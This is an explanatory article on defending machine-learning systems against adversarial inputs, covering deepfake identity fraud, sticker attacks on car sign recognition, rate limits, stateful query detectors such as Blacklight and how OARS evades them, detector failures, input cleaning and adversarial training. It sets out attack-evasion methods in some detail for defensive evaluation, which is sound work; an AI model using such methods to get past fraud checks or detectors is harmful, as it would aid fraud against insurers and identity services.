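In August 2026, Spanish police described a case that combined a software face swap with a physical forgery. They arrested a man accused of making 38 attempts to obtain digital signatures in the names of more than 30 people, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). In video calls with a certificate company, software changed his face to match the photograph on a forged identity card. The card was a physical object in front of the webcam, and he lit it with coloured household bulbs to imitate its holograms. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* classes the face swap as camera injection. The company reported a run of suspicious requests,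 and the false face slipped for a moment during a call. Police have not said how many attempts succeeded.

A gang in the Indian state of Gujarat is accused of a presentation attack. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that gang members displayed generated videos of blinking faces on screens during official identity checks. They allegedly used these videos to change the phone numbers linked to victims' national identity records, then received the victims' one-time passwords, opened bank accounts and took out loans. The camera was genuine, so checking it for tampering would not have revealed the attack.

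### What standards now require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treat the two attacks separately. For presentation attacks on remote face checks, they require an identity service to accept fewer than 7 per cent of impostors' attempts in tests that follow the ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023 standard.

That limit is less strict than it may sound. If an attacker had a 7 per cent chance each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 38 attempts would be

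1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 0.94.

Real attempts are not independent, and the Spanish case probably involved injection, to which the limit does not apply. But the calculation shows why a service also has to restrict repeated attempts.

NIST requires defenses against injection attacks but sets no maximum success rate for them. Services must use technical controls that look for signs of a false source, such as a virtual camera (software that feeds prepared video to other programs as if it came from a real camera), a program imitating a phone, or a phone whose owner has removed its built-in restrictions. They must examine all submitted media for signs of forgery, test any automated analysis on known fakes, and disclose how often it misses them. They must also send data only over authenticated, protected channels. On video calls, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to pass an object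 in front of their face, because a face-swapping program may render the movement badly.

Confirming that the camera or phone is genuine, for example through a statement signed by the device's secure hardware, is recommended but not required. This is the weak point for an operator facing a device like the Shanghai phone, because a search for known virtual cameras can miss a new one. A signature from the camera itself would at least force the attacker to tamper with hardware or steal a key.

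Europe has a separate testing specification for injection attacks. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) was provisional, with an initial life of three years. A newer edition from Sweden's standards body, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers, so a product that passes one kind of test may not have undergone the other. An operator buying a face check should ask for both results. Biometric Update reports that work has also begun on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which uses the European text as its first draft.

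### Stickers on road signs

An attacker can change the scene even if the camera is genuine and nobody has tampered with the video. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that specially designed stickers could make models misread road signs, as Evtimov and colleagues recount. The attacker needs no access to the car, so any signature on the video would still be valid.

That work used research models rather than the systems in cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sticker method (RP₂) and two later methods on four recent car models from leading US brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both, giving five pairs of car and sign.

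The researchers did not know the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They used two publicly available types of model to compute stickers, fixed the stickers to signs, and drove past at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a sign that it should have shown. They ran three trials for each of the 30 combinations of three methods, two substitute models and five pairs.

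Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. The method that had the highest transfer rate between research models, 89.8 per cent, failed against every car. RP₂, which had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time, produced one of the two successes.

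The average of 6.67 per cent does not describe any actual car. Two stickers each fooled the vulnerable model in all three runs, and an attacker who knew which stickers worked would use only those. Three runs are also very few, since a sticker that worked 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three in about one test out of 16. The slow speed matters as well, because a faster car would have less time to recognise the sign.

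### Why combining frames can help or hurt

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory partly explained the low success rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign.

With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to deceive the car at every moment when it might recognise the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to deceive it only once. Suppose that an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* moments, and that the moments are independent. The chances of success are then

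hiding a sign: *pⁿ*  
faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* is 0.8 and there are ten moments, hiding succeeds 11 per cent of the time and faking almost always succeeds. Wang and colleagues re-examined published hiding attacks with a measure that allowed for memory. Some attacks that had earlier succeeded about 50 to 90 per cent of the time now succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time, even when the attacker knew the model's parameters.

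Memory can't explain all the results on the road, though. The stickers deceived only one car, which had memory, and the only car without memory resisted all six attacks it faced. Differences between the cars' models probably mattered too.

An operator can also look for attacks by comparing a model's predictions across video frames. In experiments with video, Evtimov and colleagues found that a physical adversarial object often fooled the model in some frames but not in others. They suggest treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of attack. Glare and blur also make predictions change between frames when there is no attack, so an operator would first have to measure how many false alarms this causes.

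### What a camera costs the attacker

Evtimov and colleagues argue more broadly that few systems are impossible to attack, so a designer should try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. An attacker who has to go through a camera must alter the physical scene, which is harder than replacing the image's pixels directly. Projecting a false pedestrian on to a road takes expensive equipment or a particular arrangement. Projected patterns can also slow perception down. A printed patch takes knowledge of machine learning and, in their view, of the model's parameters. Objects that deceive depth sensors are harder to make and more conspicuous.

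The road-sign tests only partly support this. Wang and colleagues made their stickers without knowing any of the cars' parameters, so the attack required less knowledge than Evtimov and colleagues supposed. But most of the stickers failed, and an attacker would have to borrow or rent the right car to find out which ones worked, which still takes considerably more effort than sending another file to a server.

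The argument also assumes that the picture really came through the camera. The phone in the Shanghai case removed that obstacle for 1,650 yuan.

Evtimov and colleagues expect that combining unrelated kinds of input, such as a camera and a depth sensor, would make attacks even harder, but they leave measuring the effect to later research. The benefit depends on whether the same objects fool both sensors. Suppose each sensor misreads 10 per cent of an attacker's objects. If the errors are independent, only 1 per cent of the objects fool both. If the same objects fool both, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the second sensor adds no protection.

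The rule for combining the sensors also affects how many an attacker has to deceive. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to fake one. The reverse is true if the car brakes only when both sensors agree.

The insurer could apply this by asking for a short video in which the customer walks around the car. As the camera moves, a real wheel and bumper shift relative to each other, while everything in a flat print moves together. This would catch prints and ordinary screens, but not a fraudster who fixes a copy of their own number plate to a similar car that really is a wreck, because every frame and depth measurement would agree. For claims large enough to justify the expense, the insurer would have to send someone to check the chassis number.

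## Limiting and linking repeated queries

A fraudster without a copy of the insurer's model has to learn about it by sending photographs and studying the answers, which can take thousands of attempts. Provenance checks do not prevent this, because a dishonest garage employee can make every attempt with a valid login. The insurer can make the attack harder by allowing each identity fewer queries, revealing less in each answer, and detecting queries that belong to the same attack.

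### Fewer queries per identity

A rate limit caps how many inputs one account, API key or IP address may send in a given time. OWASP advises operators to estimate how many queries an attack needs and calculate how long the limit would delay it. In its example, an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute, which gives staff time to notice.

That figure assumes a single account. If an attacker has *a* accounts, each allowed *r* queries an hour, then *N* queries take *N* / *ar* hours. With 100 accounts, the week shrinks to

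10,000 / (100 × 60) ≈ 1.7 hours.

In many attacks, the attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, but can still spread the queries across many accounts. By rotating through the accounts, the attacker can send a query every 0.6 seconds while each account stays within its limit.

The value of a rate limit therefore depends on how hard it is to get an extra account. OWASP suggests making this harder with identity checks, multi-factor authentication or CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be hard for software. The insurer has an advantage because every customer account requires a paid policy. It could also limit the number of photographs per claim, since few honest customers need more than 30 to show a dent. The garages are a bigger problem because anyone who steals ten garages' passwords gets ten times the limit.

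OWASP also recommends a limit on total queries across all accounts, to restrain attackers who use many accounts. But an attacker could use up the total to shut out honest customers, so an alert may be safer than an automatic stop. Some services cannot slow down at all, including OWASP's examples of emergency dispatch and security monitoring that has to examine all traffic.

### Less information per answer

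If a service returns only labels, an attacker can still estimate a score. Suppose the insurer's API labels a photograph "repairable". The attacker sends 50 slightly altered copies, and 15 come back as "beyond repair". That share, 30 per cent, roughly measures how close the photograph is to the label the attacker wants. The label-only version of natural evolution strategies works this way.

Reconstructing each score from 50 labels can slow an attack by much less than a factor of 50. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran several targeted attacks on undefended networks before testing a defence of the same name. On CIFAR-10, natural evolution strategies took a median of 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels only, about three times as many. HopSkipJump, which never uses scores, took 957, though the comparison probably favours it because its perturbation budget used a different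 norm. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump took 12,625 queries, about four times as many as the fastest attack that used scores.

These ratios are far below the hundredfold difference between Square Attack and HopSkipJump in the earlier comparison of untargeted attacks, so an operator should not count on any fixed factor.

Where users need a score, as in some medical systems, OWASP suggests rounding it or adding noise. Rounding protects less than removing the score, because a score rounded to the nearest 10 per cent still jumps from 70 to 80 at some point, and an attacker can search for that jump as they would for a change of label. OWASP also warns that hiding scores can resemble gradient masking, which is a fragile defence on its own.

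Even so, withholding scores forces most attackers to send more near-identical inputs, which are easier to detect.

### Detecting queries that belong together

An attack that searches in small steps sends queries that closely resemble one another. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary photographs. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to detect this similarity. The detector has a feature extractor that reduces each input to a compact description, a query store that keeps the descriptions, a similarity test, and a response to queries that the test flags as too similar.

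Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) presented an early design in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Blacklight differs from it in all four parts.

| Part | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers | A fingerprint of 50 hashes |
| Query store | One per account | One for all accounts, emptied about once a day |
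| Similarity test | Average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries | More than 25 hashes in common with any one earlier query |
| Response | Ban the account | Reject the query |

Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained their feature extractor to give similar descriptions to a picture and rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if somebody submitted them all in random order. Because a ban forces the attacker to open a new account, they judged the defence by how many accounts an attack used. The Boundary Attack always succeeded eventually, but it triggered an average of 288 alarms.

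They then attacked their own defence with query blinding, which disguises each query in a way that should not change its label, for example by making the picture brighter. Their most effective version used a neural network trained to produce the disguises. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time and needed 97 accounts on average.

An attacker with only one account could instead wait for the store to discard old queries. If the store keeps each query for *t* hours and the attack would trigger *d* alarms, avoiding them all takes about *dt* hours. With 97 alarms and queries kept for 100 hours, that is 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

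But the design offers little protection if accounts are cheap, because the detector needs about 50 queries before it can raise an alarm and starts again with each new account. Li and colleagues found that it flagged fewer than 2 per cent of attack queries on CIFAR-10, and that attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

Newer attacks also need fewer accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues got past the per-account design with two accounts using Square Attack and 21 using HopSkipJump (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, 2023). The 21 is the fairer comparison with the original 97, because HopSkipJump, like the 2019 attacks, produced a chosen label using only the labels the model returned.

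### How Blacklight recognises altered copies

Blacklight makes its fingerprint in four steps:

1. It rounds every colour value to one of a few coarse levels, which removes tiny changes.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret number and applies a one-way hash function, which produces a number that nobody can practically turn back into the original values.
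4. It keeps the 50 largest results.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. If an altered copy differs from the original in a tenth of its runs, roughly 45 of the 50 hashes still match, far more than the 25 that Blacklight tolerates. The secret number stops an attacker from calculating which runs ended up in the fingerprint. The store covers all accounts, so opening a new account does not help.

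Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets: handwritten digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack could send up to 100,000 queries and, in most cases, change pixel values by up to 0.05. None succeeded. Blacklight usually detected an attack within seven queries, although detecting the slower Boundary Attack took up to 48 on average.

The 0 per cent success rate is slightly less impressive than it looks, because in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and collection, fewer than half the attacks would have finished within 100,000 queries even without a defence.

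Li and colleagues also considered a patient attacker who stops at every rejection and resumes when Blacklight next empties its store. HopSkipJump, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. But the estimate assumes that the attacker keeps sending queries similar enough for Blacklight to reject.

### How rejections can guide an attack

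Feng and colleagues abandoned that assumption. An attacker learns from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and from an ordinary answer that it was different enough. Their strategy, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), uses these responses to estimate how far apart queries have to be. It then runs an existing attack with its queries spaced accordingly, and replaces any that the defence still rejects. Wider spacing makes the attack's measurements less precise, but in most of the experiments they remained good enough.

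Chen, Carlini and Wagner had foreseen that bans would leak information. They calculated that each banned account could reveal about 5.6 bits about their feature extractor, and expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough to deceive it. OARS needs much less information because it does not have to reconstruct the detector; it mainly has to find a few suitable distances. In principle, ten reliable yes-or-no answers can locate a number to within a thousandth of its possible range.

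Feng and colleagues tested six attacks with and without OARS, again allowing up to 100,000 queries. Besides Blacklight, they attacked PIHA, which also compares hashes across all accounts, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. CelebA-HQ is a collection of face photographs. Each attack had 100 inputs to alter, with a budget of 0.05 for pictures and 0.2 for malware.

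| Defence and data | Best success of the unmodified attacks | Success with OARS, worst to best attack | Average queries for the best attack with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | 0% | 73–100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 67–99% | 191 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 46–100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 39% | 70–100% | 175 |
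| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% | 30–100% | 615 |

The often-repeated rise in attack success from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent describes natural evolution strategies against Blacklight. Without OARS, they failed every time, even with query blinding. Query blinding alone helped Square Attack, which then beat Blacklight on 33 per cent of inputs from CIFAR-10, 25 per cent from ImageNet and 14 per cent from CelebA-HQ, and PIHA on 35 per cent from CIFAR-10. Even with OARS, HopSkipJump succeeded only half the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, and the Boundary Attack 38 per cent of the time. These lower rates offer defenders limited protection, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one unmodified attack beat it on 91 per cent of inputs.

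HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the attack behind the three-year estimate, now succeeded against Blacklight 82 per cent of the time, with an average of 1,615 queries. At typical commercial prices, evading a detector usually added less than a dollar to the cost of an attack, and at most about $18.

A strict rate limit could still slow such an attack. At the insurer's limit of 20 photographs a day, 1,615 queries from one account would take 81 days.

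Text classifiers may have the same problem. On 100 film reviews, Blacklight reduced the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100 per cent to zero. A preliminary version of OARS raised it back to 78 per cent, but changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

### Attempts to repair the defence

Feng and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adjusting Blacklight to reject queries even when they are less alike. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent on about a million small pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. At those rates, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

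Other feature extractors did no better. OARS still succeeded 99 and 96 per cent of the time against two established methods of recognising altered copies of a picture. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together on CIFAR-10, the best attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

A service could also hide its rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker might recognise the pattern of random answers. Worse, somebody who sent the same picture twice could get a wrong label without altering it, so the defence itself would damage integrity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest the gentler measure of delaying each ban so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused it. The delay also gives the attacker some extra queries.

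AdvQDet, a detector from 2024, was developed in response to OARS, and its developers claim that it withstands the attack. Blacklight's developers had also tried to defeat their own defence, using noise, rotated pictures and larger steps, before outsiders found a better method. Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and the per-account design all failed against independent attackers who adapted to them. An operator considering AdvQDet should look for the same kind of outside test before relying on it.

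Another possible clue is a rise in the model's confidence across queries, which OWASP notes tends to happen during a search for an adversarial example. An operator can record the scores internally even if the service returns only labels. But a customer who retakes a blurred photograph until it is sharp may produce a similar rise, so the pattern is better used as a reason to investigate than as grounds for a ban.

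### False alarms and stored pictures

Blacklight's low false-alarm rates were measured on collections of mostly unrelated pictures. A fixed camera overlooking a car park at night sends thousands of nearly identical frames, and Blacklight would probably reject most of them. Even unrelated pictures can cause false alarms if they share enough background. Li and colleagues used longer runs of pixels for handwritten digits because so much of each picture is black.

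The operator could exempt a camera whose identity it has verified, but an attacker might exploit the exemption, as with the Cylance whitelist. It is safer to learn how similar that camera's frames normally are and look for departures from that pattern. Exact duplicates, such as a photograph that a customer uploads again after a lost connection, are easier to handle because the service can return its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

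Bans make false alarms more costly. If 0.1 per cent of a garage's ordinary photographs triggered alarms independently, a garage that sent 1,000 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of losing its account:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-positive rate. The insurer's garages photograph similar dents on similar cars all day, so the insurer should measure the false-positive rate on their pictures before turning on any automatic response.

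Stateful detection also requires the operator to store what people sent. Storing whole pictures creates a privacy risk if somebody steals them, and the insurer's pictures may show faces, homes and number plates. The 256-number descriptions reveal less about a picture, though they may still reveal something. Blacklight's hashes are safer because a thief could not turn them back into a photograph, but a thief who also stole the secret number could check whether a particular photograph had been sent.

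Storing queries for longer protects better against patient attackers. In the example with 97 alarms, reducing storage from 100 hours to 24 would cut the attacker's wait from 404 days to 97. OWASP notes that legal and privacy rules may limit how long an operator can keep such records.

### Attacks with nothing to link

An attack that needs fewer queries leaves less evidence. Li and colleagues simulated an idealised attacker who could work out the gradient perfectly and needed only about three queries. Blacklight missed 19 per cent of these attacks.

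A transfer attack evades all three controls because the attacker searches on another model. One query is within any rate limit, the attack does not need a score, and the store contains no earlier version for comparison. Chen, Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker a substitute model trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures as the target. The undefended target misclassified 73.8 per cent of the pictures produced by the single-step attack on the substitute, compared with 7.8 per cent of unaltered pictures. When the attacker wanted a particular label, the success rate was only 18.8 per cent. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend combining stateful detection with a model trained to resist transferred examples, as do Li and colleagues.

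Some attackers do not need a substitute. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their classifier was 92 per cent accurate, so an attacker who wanted any misclassified picture could expect to find one after about 13 ordinary attempts. A fraudster needs an error that leads to a payment, which would probably take longer to find. But each photograph can show a different car, so a similarity test would have no basis for linking them.

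## Screening single inputs and hardening the model behind the screen

When a photograph arrives alone, in the right format and from a valid account, the insurer can still use software to inspect it and reject or clean it before it reaches the model. The insurer can also train the model so that small changes to a photograph no longer mislead it.

Researchers have worked on screening inputs and hardening models for over a decade, but most of their defences failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three studies in which adaptive attacks beat ten detectors, seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and all 13 defences in a later sample.

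### Unusual inputs and hostile inputs

Anomaly detection flags inputs that differ markedly from the training data, without requiring knowledge of what an attack looks like. A typical detector reduces each picture to a short description, measures its distance from the descriptions of training pictures, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. OWASP advises operators to run the detector on ordinary traffic and set the threshold where the number of false alarms is still acceptable.

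Such a detector would help flag the photograph of a dog that the insurer's model labelled "cosmetic damage", because a dog looks nothing like the cars in the training data. It might also flag a newly released car, which is unusual but harmless.

By contrast, an adversarial photograph made by changing each pixel value by two brightness steps is far closer to the original than two genuine photographs of the same dent are to each other. OWASP therefore considers anomaly detection often ineffective against adversarial examples, with a partial exception for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker adds to part of a picture.

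A detector could still work if adversarial examples shared some hidden trait. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined several candidate traits in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One detector compared the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images to estimate how typical the image was of its class. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. A likely reason is that the attack had pushed their representations towards the middle of the wrong class.

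Another detector seemed to work on handwritten digits, because certain rare pixel patterns were much stronger in the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in ordinary digits. The attack had made some of them slightly positive. The same test found no difference between ordinary and adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs, so the detector relied on a peculiarity of the digit dataset.

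### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One did not know the detector existed, one knew all its parameters, and one knew how the defender had trained it but had to train a copy on other data.

Even attackers unaware of the detector did better than the original papers had suggested. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of adversarial examples from older attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it. The best version they could train caught 81 per cent of the adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of unmodified images.

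To beat a detector they knew, they treated "this is an attack" as one more label. Suppose a classifier gives ten labels the scores *Z*₁ to *Z*₁₀, and a detector returns a number *D* that is positive when it raises an alarm. They combined the two into a classifier with an eleventh score:

*Z*₁₁ = (*D* + 1) · max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*₁₀).

As long as the largest ordinary score is positive, the eleventh label has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier. If the attack produces the desired label, the original classifier has mislabeled the altered picture and the detector has failed to flag it.

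This method always succeeded against a detector that had caught 98 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when those attacks were not designed to evade it. The average size of the change, measured by Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that read the inner layers, the average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 and remained invisible.

One detector that was harder to defeat randomly switched off parts of the network, repeated the prediction, and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a developer who stopped testing there would have reported a success. But Carlini and Wagner found that the function they had given the attack to optimise was badly scaled, and with a different function the attack defeated the detector.

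All ten detectors eventually failed, though some were harder to evade than others. On handwritten digits, attackers had to raise the average change to 3.81 to evade the test of how typical a picture was, and people could begin to notice a change of that size. The study used only small pictures, but it refutes the idea that adversarial examples must look statistically unusual.

### What a reliable detector would imply

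In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the altered picture correctly.

Suppose a detector is robust up to distance *ε* around an honest photograph *x*. It labels *x* correctly, and for every picture within *ε* of *x* it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. An attacker now moves *x* by at most *ε*/2, to *x′*. The detector can be turned into a classifier as follows:

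1. If the detector accepts *x′*, use its label, which must be right.
2. If it rejects *x′*, search all pictures within *ε*/2 of *x′* for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because *x* itself is within that distance.
3. Use the label of whichever picture the search finds. That picture is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from *x*, and the detector accepted it, so the label must be right.

A detector that is robust to changes of size *ε* therefore yields a classifier robust to changes of half that size. Nobody could run this classifier, because the search would take far too long. But Tramèr argues that a shortage of training data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector's claimed success implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the claim is probably wrong.

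He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One had a claimed accuracy of 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best actual classifier reached 30 per cent.

The proof holds only for a true measure of distance, in which two steps of *ε*/2 can never add up to more than *ε*. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the result does not apply to patches. The result also concerns the worst possible attack, and counts every clean image that the detector rejects as an error. Many of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst case. Some of the developers may have meant to claim less, but an operator who needs protection against adaptive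 attackers still can't rely on the published figures.

### Ten thousand alarms for ten attacks

Even a detector that performs as advertised can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the insurer receives a million photographs a year, of which ten are adversarial, and its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest photographs. It will produce

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms and  
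999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 per cent. At the 81 per cent detection rate and 28 per cent false-alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner measured, the insurer would get 280,000 false alarms and eight true ones.

Automatically rejecting every flagged photograph would block 10,000 legitimate ones to stop ten attacks, and an attacker might deliberately cause more of these false rejections. But the insurer can still use the alarms if its response does little harm when an alarm is false. OWASP lists milder responses, such as logging the event, slowing a session, watching an account more closely, or temporarily adding human oversight.

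In the insurer's case, 10,000 alarms a year come to about 27 a day. If an assessor spends two minutes on each, the review takes about 333 hours a year. The assessor only has to check whether the label fits the picture, not find the altered pixels, and most people can see that an intact car is not beyond repair. If the model mislabels 5 per cent of honest photographs, the same review would also correct about 500 ordinary mistakes.

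The insurer could reduce the work by reviewing only alarms on claims that would lead to a large payment. It could also require a second sign of an attack. If an independent check had the same error rates, about 100 false alarms and 9.8 true ones would remain. Two detectors that examine the same pixels are unlikely to be independent, so the second sign should come from elsewhere, such as the claims history or a run of similar queries.

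These figures assume that attackers know nothing about the detector. If the ten fraudsters adapt to it, the 9.9 true alarms could fall to zero while the 10,000 false alarms continue. Reviewing randomly chosen photographs would find few attacks, but a fraudster could not avoid review by changing pixels.

### Cleaning the picture before the model reads it

An operator can also alter every picture slightly to try to destroy any perturbation while keeping the car recognizable. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a lower bit depth rounds each colour to a coarser level. Other methods add random noise, apply a median filter, or resize the picture by a random amount. Feature squeezing combines simplifications of this kind. Its first version was a detector that raised an alarm if the model's answers for the original and simplified pictures differed too much.

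Cleaning inputs can work well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. *MissClick* (2026) tested it on models that are given a screenshot and return the point where a program should click. Either JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of an untargeted attack on one model from 75 per cent to below 21 per cent. Compression also reduced that model's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2 to 79.3 per cent. The paper makes no claims about attackers who prepare for the cleaning.

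Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, ran the missing test on a different system. A small image classifier on a device answers when its confidence is high and passes other pictures to a larger model in the cloud. The attack changes pictures by at most eight brightness steps to lower that confidence. It raised the share of the 1,000 test pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent.

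The team tried twelve defences, which were different settings of six methods: JPEG compression, lower bit depth, random noise, a median filter, random resizing and feature squeezing. Strong JPEG compression worked best against an attacker unaware of the defence, but 85.6 per cent of pictures still went to the cloud. Under adaptive attacks, at least 99.8 per cent of pictures went to the cloud with all twelve defences.

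The adaptive attacks used two standard techniques. The first deals with rounding and compression, which give no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and occasionally makes the result jump. The attacker runs the compressed picture through the model, then calculates the gradient as if compression had changed nothing, which works because compression leaves the picture nearly the same. The second deals with random methods by averaging the gradient over eight random draws at each step.

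Gu and colleagues attacked the model's confidence rather than its label, and lowering a model's confidence may be easier than making it give a chosen wrong answer. They also allowed large changes to the pictures. Without any cleaning, a change of half a brightness step was enough to send nearly every picture to the cloud, and the adaptive attacks could make changes 16 times as large. Some of the twelve defences might have helped against smaller changes. The defences also reduced the small model's 73.1 per cent accuracy on unattacked pictures by up to 6.1 points.

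Purification, a more ambitious kind of cleaning, uses a generative model trained on ordinary pictures to replace each received picture with a similar but more typical one. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) mentions promising results on ImageNet from a method that reshapes adversarial images to resemble clean data. However, most of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images already scored as more typical than the originals, which is a reason for caution. The insurer would also have to check that a model trained on ordinary cars did not smooth away dents. Before relying on purification, the insurer should ask for tests in which the attacker knew the generative model and calculated the attack through it.

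### A transformation with a secret key

An attacker can prepare for JPEG compression because the algorithm is public. Nasr and colleagues looked for a transformation of Gmail's files that an attacker could not copy. They aimed only to stop Magika, the file-type model, from being the easiest part of the system to attack.

They first tried retraining the model from a different random start and keeping the new parameters private. Attacks computed on a single substitute model and limited to changing ten bytes then succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded much more often. Hiding which bytes of the file the model read had a similar weakness. With enough substitutes, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker could reduce the work by sending test files to find the hidden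 positions.

The version that Google deployed divides the model's input into 16-byte blocks and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't easily tell how changing a byte will affect what the model receives. Full encryption uses more rounds, which would make the scrambled block so sensitive to every change that the model could no longer learn from it.

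The defence held up well even when the attacker trained 512 substitute models with other keys, and it added less than a microsecond per file. It does not stop an attacker who has the key and parameters, or one who can send very many queries. The team also doubts that it would suit tasks with subtler patterns than file types. It would probably not suit photographs of dents, because scrambling the pixel values would destroy the edges and textures that an image model relies on.

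### Training the model on attacks

Ordinary training chooses parameters *θ* that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst picture an attacker could produce from each of them:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the perturbation *δ* that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. In practice, the computer takes a batch of training pictures, attacks them with a few steps of projected gradient descent, updates the model to label the altered pictures correctly, and repeats with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues trained their hardened CIFAR-10 network this way.

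If each image needs seven attack steps, adversarial training takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. The attack may not find the worst perturbation, so developers have to test the finished model with other attacks.

The best robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, is still well below ordinary accuracy. In 2021, Tramèr put the best result on CIFAR-10 without extra training data at about 79 per cent for changes of up to four brightness steps. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, lists newer results, but an operator should compare only figures measured on the same pictures with the same norm and budget.

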